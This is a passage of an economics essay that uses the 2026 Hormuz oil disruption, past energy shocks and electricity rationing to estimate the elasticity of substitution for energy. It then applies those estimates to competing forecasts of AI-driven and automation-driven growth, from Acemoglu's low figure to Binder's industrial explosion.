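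The IMF also estimated the closure's effect separately. Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports that closing the strait would have cut world growth by 0.9 points without any offsetting response, but actually cut it by about 0.3 points. However, the IMF expected the economies of Bahrain, Iraq, Kuwait and Qatar to shrink by more than 10 percent, and Al-Monitor's *IMF upgrades 2026 growth forecast but warns of 'split' outlook* (2026) reports its warning that low-income countries remained vulnerable. Poor countries can suffer badly without lowering world GDP much, because their output is a small part of the total.

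The 20 percent cut eased in June, when shipments picked up after an agreement between the United States and Iran, as World Oil's *Hormuz reopening gains momentum as tankers resume transit* (2026) describes. Shipments slowed again after clashes in July. Because of the interruption, Krugman's condition of three more months of closure was never quite met. In early December, AsiaOne's *Oil extends rally as mounting attacks on Gulf shipping raise supply concerns* (2026) reported that Gulf oil exports in November were more than 80 percent of their prewar level. If the Gulf normally supplies a fifth of the world's oil, the remaining gap was less than 4 percent of world supply, about the size of the 1979 shortfall.

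The strait was still dangerous. Several tankers struck mines at the start of December, and Brent crude, the international benchmark, cost about $95 a barrel. On October 22, the ship-tracking site *Is the Strait of Hormuz Open?* (hormuz.now, 2026) had counted visible traffic at only 4 percent of normal, which is hard to reconcile with the export figures. Some oil leaves the Gulf region by pipeline, and ships that switch off their transponders aren't counted, but these may not explain the whole difference.

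### Substitution and stocks

The 0.6 points of growth that the IMF thinks the world avoided losing do not measure how easily people can do without oil. Xinhua lists four reasons for the smaller loss: Gulf producers rerouted exports, other countries produced more, owners of stored oil drew down their stocks, and the world economy needed less oil per unit of output. Rerouting and extra production reduced the shortage, and drawing down stocks postponed it. Only the lower need for oil concerns demand, and much of that reflects decades of more efficient engines and a shift toward services rather than a quick response to the war.

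Suppose the world loses 10 million barrels of oil a day and replaces 6 million of them from storage. Users cut back by only 4 million, so the price and the damage are like those of a much smaller shortage. When the stocks run out, users face the full 10 million, and refilling the tanks later adds to demand. International Intrigue's *Why the IMF is so chill* gives China's large reserves as one reason for the mild damage. China also cut its crude imports and refinery output. The fall in imports alone doesn't show how much less oil the country burned, because refineries could use stored crude instead.

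When σ is low, stocks reduce the total harm as well as delay it, because two small cuts reduce output less than one large cut. With oil at 1.8 percent of spending and σ at 0.08, a 20 percent cut for one year reduces that year's output by 1.7 percent. If stocks spread the same shortage over two years, at 10 percent a year, the total lost output is about 0.7 percent of a year's output. But this works only if supply recovers before the stocks run out. In October the IMF warned that inventories were approaching levels at which prices could jump, and its forecast assumed that the strait would reopen in March 2027.

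Some evidence points to real adjustment. The Irish Examiner's *IMF* reports that some countries shifted to new energy sources or curbed demand, and a research group at CNOOC, a Chinese state oil company, suggested in December that China's oil demand may already have peaked. Neither report separates people who found a substitute from people who went without. Goldman found that demand fell more in poorer countries and lower-value industries, which limits the loss of GDP but not necessarily the hardship.

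### Electricity in poorer countries

Many poorer countries have chronic rather than sudden shortages, which allows a different test, of how much they would gain from a better supply. If electricity and other inputs are complements, Hulten's formula should overstate the benefit of a large improvement. But research on power cuts suggests that the long-run gain can be larger than the formula predicts.

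The short-run effects of electricity shortages are modest. In a 2016 paper on Indian factories, Allcott, Collard-Wexler and O'Connell used changes in the water available to hydroelectric dams to separate the effect of shortages from other influences. They estimated that India's average level of shortages reduced factories' revenues by 5 to 10 percent. Productivity fell by much less, because factories could keep most of their materials and use them when the power returned. Small factories without generators were affected most.

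Fried and Lagakos (2023) built a model that allows firms to respond over a longer period. In it, ending power cuts has a small effect at first, as in the short-run studies, but the effect grows much larger as existing firms expand and new ones open. A survey of existing factories would miss this because it can't include factories that were never built due to unreliable power.

These gains are consistent with the theory of complements, because rationed electricity breaks the conditions of Hulten's theorem. Suppose grid power costs 10 cents a unit, and a factory pays 30 cents a unit to run a generator during power cuts. The factory values another unit from the grid at 30 cents, but that unit adds only 10 cents to the electricity company's sales. A Domar weight based on those sales therefore understates the value of better supply by a factor of three, even for a small improvement.

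Changes in investment can also make long-run gains and losses larger than Hulten's formula implies. Baqaee explains that capital earns more than it costs to maintain, because its owners want compensation for risk and for waiting. In the United States, capital income is around 35 percent of GDP, while investment is around 20 percent. Building up more capital can therefore raise long-run consumption, and letting the capital stock shrink can lower it. Baqaee and Hannes Malmberg found that a US trade war could reduce American consumption by 2.6 percent when the capital stock adjusts, but by only 0.6 percent when it is fixed. A small loss in the first year of an energy shortage may therefore understate the loss from a permanent one.

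### Much larger cuts

Each of the three shortages involved far less than half of an economy's energy. The 1970s shortfall was 13 percent of oil, and oil was less than half of the world's energy supply. Germany used about 20 percent less gas, but gas provided only about a quarter of its energy, so the direct reduction was around 5 percent of the total. Users of oil and gas could also turn to coal, electricity or foreign suppliers. An economy short of every kind of energy would have fewer alternatives, and the world as a whole can't import energy.

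Cuts of this size also provide little evidence about σ, the number that matters most for larger cuts. The table uses a CES production function, with oil at 1.8 percent of spending, to compare the σ of 0.08 that fits the 1970s with a σ of 0.5.

| Cut in oil supply | Loss of output, σ = 0.08 | Loss of output, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 20 percent | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| 30 percent | 6.1% | 0.8% |
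| 50 percent | 29% | 1.8% |

After a 10 percent cut, the losses implied by the two values differ by 0.2 percent of output, which is too little to detect in GDP when wars, interest rates and investment booms are also moving it. An economy's success in coping with a cut of that size is therefore consistent with either value. After a 50 percent cut, one value implies a worse collapse than most countries suffered in the Great Depression, while the other implies a mild recession.

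The price of oil is better evidence about the elasticity of substitution (σ) than GDP is, because a low σ makes the price rise steeply even when output barely falls. But a σ estimated from a small cut could be too high for a large one, because people cut the least essential uses first. Households, for example, turn down the heating before hospitals do. New equipment raises σ over several years, so how much an economy could produce with half its energy depends partly on how quickly the supply falls.

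## How the argument is used about AI and explosive growth

While people still do many tasks, economists use the argument about energy's share to estimate how much output can rise when AI improves only some tasks. The argument also applies if machines eventually do all the work, because labor would then stop being the scarce input and something else, most likely energy, would have to take its place.

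### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known low forecast applies Hulten's theorem directly. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025) treats AI as a cut in the cost of certain tasks, so the gain in TFP is those tasks' share of GDP multiplied by the average saving. Acemoglu took about 20 percent of tasks as exposed to AI and assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6 percent. Two early experiments, on writing and customer service, suggested labor savings averaging 27 percent, or about 14 percent of the tasks' total cost. Multiplying this cost saving by the 4.6 percent share gives a 0.66 percent rise in TFP over the decade. Acemoglu then lowered this to less than 0.53 percent because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn. He expected AI to help less where good decisions depend on context and nobody can measure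 success objectively.

With Acemoglu's inputs, it hardly matters that Hulten's theorem covers only small changes, which is why critics say it can't be used for something as large as AI. If 4.6 percent of tasks become 14.4 percent cheaper, an exact CES calculation gives a gain of 0.67 percent with fixed proportions, 0.69 percent with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, and 0.72 percent under Cobb–Douglas. For bigger improvements to the same tasks, replacing Hulten's formula with the exact calculation lowers the estimate. If AI did the tasks for free, Hulten's formula would put no limit on the gain, because it keeps their weight at 4.6 percent however cheap they become. With σ at 0.5, output would rise by only about 10 percent, even if everyone who used to do those tasks moved to other work.

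The estimate would therefore be much larger only if AI improved many more tasks. If AI halved the cost of tasks that make up half of GDP, the same calculation would give a gain of 37 percent, or about 3 percent a year for ten years. Most of the disagreement is about the numbers used in this calculation. Jones and Tonetti (2026) note in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points of extra TFP growth a year, roughly ten times his figure.

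Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, objects that Acemoglu's widely cited forecast that AI will add about 1 percent to GDP essentially holds AI at its 2023 abilities for ten years. This is a better criticism than the objection about small changes. By Binder's account, researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code, which is hard to reconcile with the forecast's savings of 27 percent on a twentieth of all tasks. Acemoglu's figure is a reasonable estimate for the AI of 2023 but probably much too low for the decade as a whole.

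### Jones and Tonetti's weak links

More capable AI doesn't remove the problem of complements. Aghion, Jones and Jones earlier suggested that growth may depend less on what we do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Jones and Tonetti build a model around this idea. Output comes from a fixed set of tasks, and either people or machines can do each one. The elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3.

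They start with an extreme case in which software becomes unlimited. Software is about 2 percent of GDP, so with σ at 0.5 the economy becomes only about 2 percent richer, for the same reason that unlimited energy added 5.3 percent in the earlier example. With σ at 0.3 the gain is less than 1 percent. They then suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, and find that output rises by 18 percent.

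That last figure is low partly because the formula holds the output of all other tasks fixed, which leaves the people who used to do cognitive work idle. If they moved to the remaining tasks and did them as well as the people already there, those tasks would have 50 percent more workers and machines, and the gain would be nearly 80 percent. The short-run gain would be smaller, because lawyers can't quickly retrain as electricians. For software, the same adjustment raises the gain only from about 2 percent to 4 percent. Binder relies on this movement of workers when he argues that if people must still do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more people.

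Jones and Tonetti's growth projections do let workers move. They assume that machines improve faster than people and gradually take over more tasks, which raises output. Some of the extra output pays for research that improves the machines further. Projected output in 2060 is 19 percent above its old trend in their January 2026 draft and 13 percent above it in their March draft. The newest figures are in Jones's (2026) slides for a May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. If automation continues as in the past, growth rises from 2 percent to 3 percent over several decades. If every kind of machine improves as fast as computers have, growth reaches 7.3 percent in 2030 and 13 percent in 2040, compared with 9.6 percent for 2040 in the March draft.

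In the March version of the faster scenario, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. No real economy could reach infinite income; the result means only that growth in the model speeds up without limit. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. So Jones and Tonetti don't rule out explosive growth, but they think it will take decades because, as Jones puts it, "the vast majority of the weak links" must be removed first.

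The timing depends on how fast the share of tasks that people still do is shrinking, which is hard to measure. The formula in the March draft implies that growth eventually explodes if that share shrinks by more than about 1.75 percent a year. Jones and Tonetti put the historical rate at 1.7 percent. To get this figure, they had ChatGPT list essential tasks and estimate how far firms had automated each one at different dates, a method they call "heroic". If the true rate were half as high, their estimate of how much faster machines improve than people would drop from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1. Even below the threshold, growth in their cautious scenario would eventually approach 19 percent a year, but so slowly that it would make little difference this century.

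Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, replied to the January draft by picking out the assumptions that keep growth slow:

- New ideas improve all tasks through one common stock of knowledge, so researchers can't concentrate on the bottlenecks.
- The model has no separate stock of AI ideas, so AI can't speed up its own improvement.
- Firms can't build up a stock of digital workers the way they build up machines.
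- Machines replace people at a task or leave it alone, and never help a person do it better.
- The process that produces ideas stays as it was over the past 40 years or more, whatever AI does for scientists.

Hassler and colleagues found a burst of energy-saving invention after oil prices rose in the 1970s, which supports Coey's point about directing research. If human labor on a few tasks became the scarcest thing in the economy, inventors would have an even stronger reason to work on those tasks. Coey doesn't offer a rival model, though, so it's unclear how much faster growth would be.

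Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 and attributes nearly all of its disagreement with Jones to when robots will match people at general physical work. The blogger expects this around 2030, while Jones's slower scenario implies the 2040s or later. The post also argues that σ stops mattering once human labor is no longer the weak link, and that later limits will look more like energy. But σ matters for any input that grows slowly, including energy.

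### An economy with no more energy

Suppose energy is 5 percent of spending and its supply stays fixed, while everything else grows by 30 percent a year. After ten years the economy has 13.8 times as much of everything except energy.

| Year | Output, σ = 0.5 | Energy's share of spending | Output, σ = 0.2 | Energy's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 1 | 5% |
| 1 | 1.3 | 6% | 1.3 | 13% |
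| 3 | 2.1 | 10% | 1.8 | 55% |
| 5 | 3.3 | 16% | 2.1 | 91% |
| 10 | 8.4 | 42% | 2.1 | almost 100% |

With σ at 0.5, output rises 8.4 times and is still growing at about 16 percent a year at the end of the decade. With σ at 0.2, growth is 27 percent in the first year but less than 2 percent by the sixth. The two economies are similar for the first year or two, so it would be hard to tell from early growth where the limit was.

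Energy prices would be a better warning sign. By year five, energy costs about 11 times its starting price if σ is 0.5, and about 38 times if σ is 0.2. Building power stations would be very profitable at those prices, so the energy supply is unlikely to stay fixed. If it grew by 10 percent a year instead, output with σ at 0.2 would reach 5.5 times its starting level after ten years. An automated economy's growth rate therefore depends largely on how fast it could expand its energy supply or learn to use energy more efficiently.

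### Making more energy

Binder estimates this from US government input–output tables, which show what each industry buys from every other. He adds data on the buildings and equipment each industry owns, and assumes that robots and computers replace all workers. He then uses the mathematician John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand if it reinvests everything it makes. For example, a set of factories that produced 60 percent of its own replacement value each year, after covering materials and wear, could grow by 60 percent a year. Binder applies this method to 402 industries at once and finds that physical output could double roughly every year. If the economy reinvested only half of its output, it would double every 20 months.

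In this calculation, every industry keeps using its inputs in today's proportions, except that workers are replaced. The elasticity of substitution (σ) is effectively zero, the most pessimistic assumption. Growth is still explosive because the energy industry expands along with everything else.

Energy output would grow slowly at first. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, sets out a more detailed version of the calculation. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2 Transition Dynamics* projects that output of machinery and metals doubles within months of full automation, but that energy output can't double in the first two years. Power stations need a lot of capital, and the energy industry is already large, which leaves less room to expand it by redirecting resources from the rest of the economy. If people save half of GDP and construction takes six months,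 energy output takes 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again, which is growth of about 17 percent a year followed by about 35 percent.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power* looks at energy payback time, the time a power source takes to produce the energy needed to build it. An industry's payback time can also include all its other inputs. By this broader measure, solar power built with current technology has a payback time of about 1.6 years. If panels each year produce 64 percent of what it takes to replace them, and all of that goes into making more panels, their number doubles in about 13 months at best. Every other industry in the calculation has a payback time of less than two months. Even so, making energy free would raise the economy's maximum growth rate by only about 30 percent, because machine tools and steel would soon become the bottleneck.

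The post also describes a much lighter solar system, with panels that last one year instead of 25. Even counting storage, 1,000 kilometers of transmission and the energy used to build the factories, the system could double in about 16 days. But nobody has built it, and it relies on perovskite tandem cells, which manufacturers don't yet produce at scale. The estimate based on existing panels is much safer to rely on, and its doubling time is already short enough for explosive growth.

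Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that models of this kind need output to rise in exact proportion to capital, and that if it rises even slightly less, diminishing returns eventually set in. That is true, but growth can take a long time to slow much. If a 1 percent increase in capital raised output by 0.95 percent, the growth rate of the capital stock would fall by only about 11 percent after capital had grown tenfold. Minerals and land could cause such diminishing returns, though Binder points out that mining is only about 1 percent of output. Oil is the exception, because he expects the cheap reserves to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. He puts the doubling time closer to two years if solar, batteries and nuclear power replace fossil fuels.

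The Industrial Revolution is a precedent for escaping a scarce input. *Explosive growth from substitution* describes research on this period, when population, wages and capital all grew quickly from 1750. Land should have become very expensive, but rents stayed nearly flat, most likely because coal replaced firewood and other products of the land. However, the change took generations.

### Power for data centers

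The data center boom is a small-scale test of how energy suppliers respond to a rush of demand. Haver Analytics, a data company, suggests that data centers could account for nearly half of the growth in US electricity demand this decade. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) warns that energy bottlenecks could delay the spread of AI.

Data center builders can afford to pay extra to get power sooner. According to *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, power generation is only about 7 percent of a data center's cost. Doubling the price of power plants would add about 7 percent to the project's cost, which may be worth paying to open sooner. For 100 gigawatts of gas power, the extra payment would be about $100 billion, which is what turbine manufacturers together would invest in 20 years at current rates. Energy's small share of costs makes this bottleneck easier to clear, because buyers can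 bid the price up a long way before they give up. But turbine makers still need time to build factories, and they may hesitate to do so if they doubt that the boom will last. Buyers' willingness to pay is good evidence that supply will grow, but much weaker evidence that it will grow fast enough for the economy to double every year or two.

### Moll and Imas's case for slower growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI's abilities are exploding and that standard theory permits explosive growth. But they consider growth above 10 percent "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years and call 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. Even at 4.7 percent a year, an economy doubles in 15 years, which would be an enormous change.

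They argue that double-digit growth requires several conditions to hold at the same time. Firms must automate quickly across the whole economy, and someone must buy what they produce. AI must also automate research and must not cause destructive cyberattacks. People must keep spending heavily on what machines make, rather than on scarce physical inputs or on work they want other people to do.

Hulten's theorem explains why spending matters. Suppose machine-made goods are half of GDP and double in a year, while everything else grows by 2 percent. GDP grows by about 51 percent. If those goods become so cheap that their share falls to 10 percent, the same doubling adds only 10 points, and GDP grows by about 12 percent. Binder measures physical output and doesn't convert it into GDP, so his forecast and theirs could both come true. But they disagree about what people would buy. Binder expects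 countries and companies to reinvest most of their output to keep up with rivals, which would keep spending on machines high. He also assumes no new technology, so if his calculation is right, explosive growth in physical output doesn't require automated research.

Moll and Imas have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033. The result won't settle much, because someone who expects full automation in 2032 could also expect them to win. Even in the LessWrong calculation, energy output takes years to double.

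Moll was one of the economists who argued in 2022 that Germany could cope without Russian gas, and he now counts scarce inputs among the obstacles to growth. The two views are compatible because low substitution can limit growth even when a modest shortage does little damage. In the earlier German example with σ at 0.1, losing 30 percent of the gas reduced output by only 2.3 percent. With the same σ and no additional gas, output could never rise by more than 67 percent, however much the economy had of everything else.

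But those figures apply to a short period and a fixed supply. Germany coped partly by finding other suppliers, and firms have far more ways to adapt over 10 or 15 years than in one winter. Moll's experience in 2022 is therefore a reason to doubt that energy in particular will hold growth to 4 or 5 percent. His case is stronger where it rests on slow adoption and on work that people want humans to do, because building more power stations would solve neither problem.
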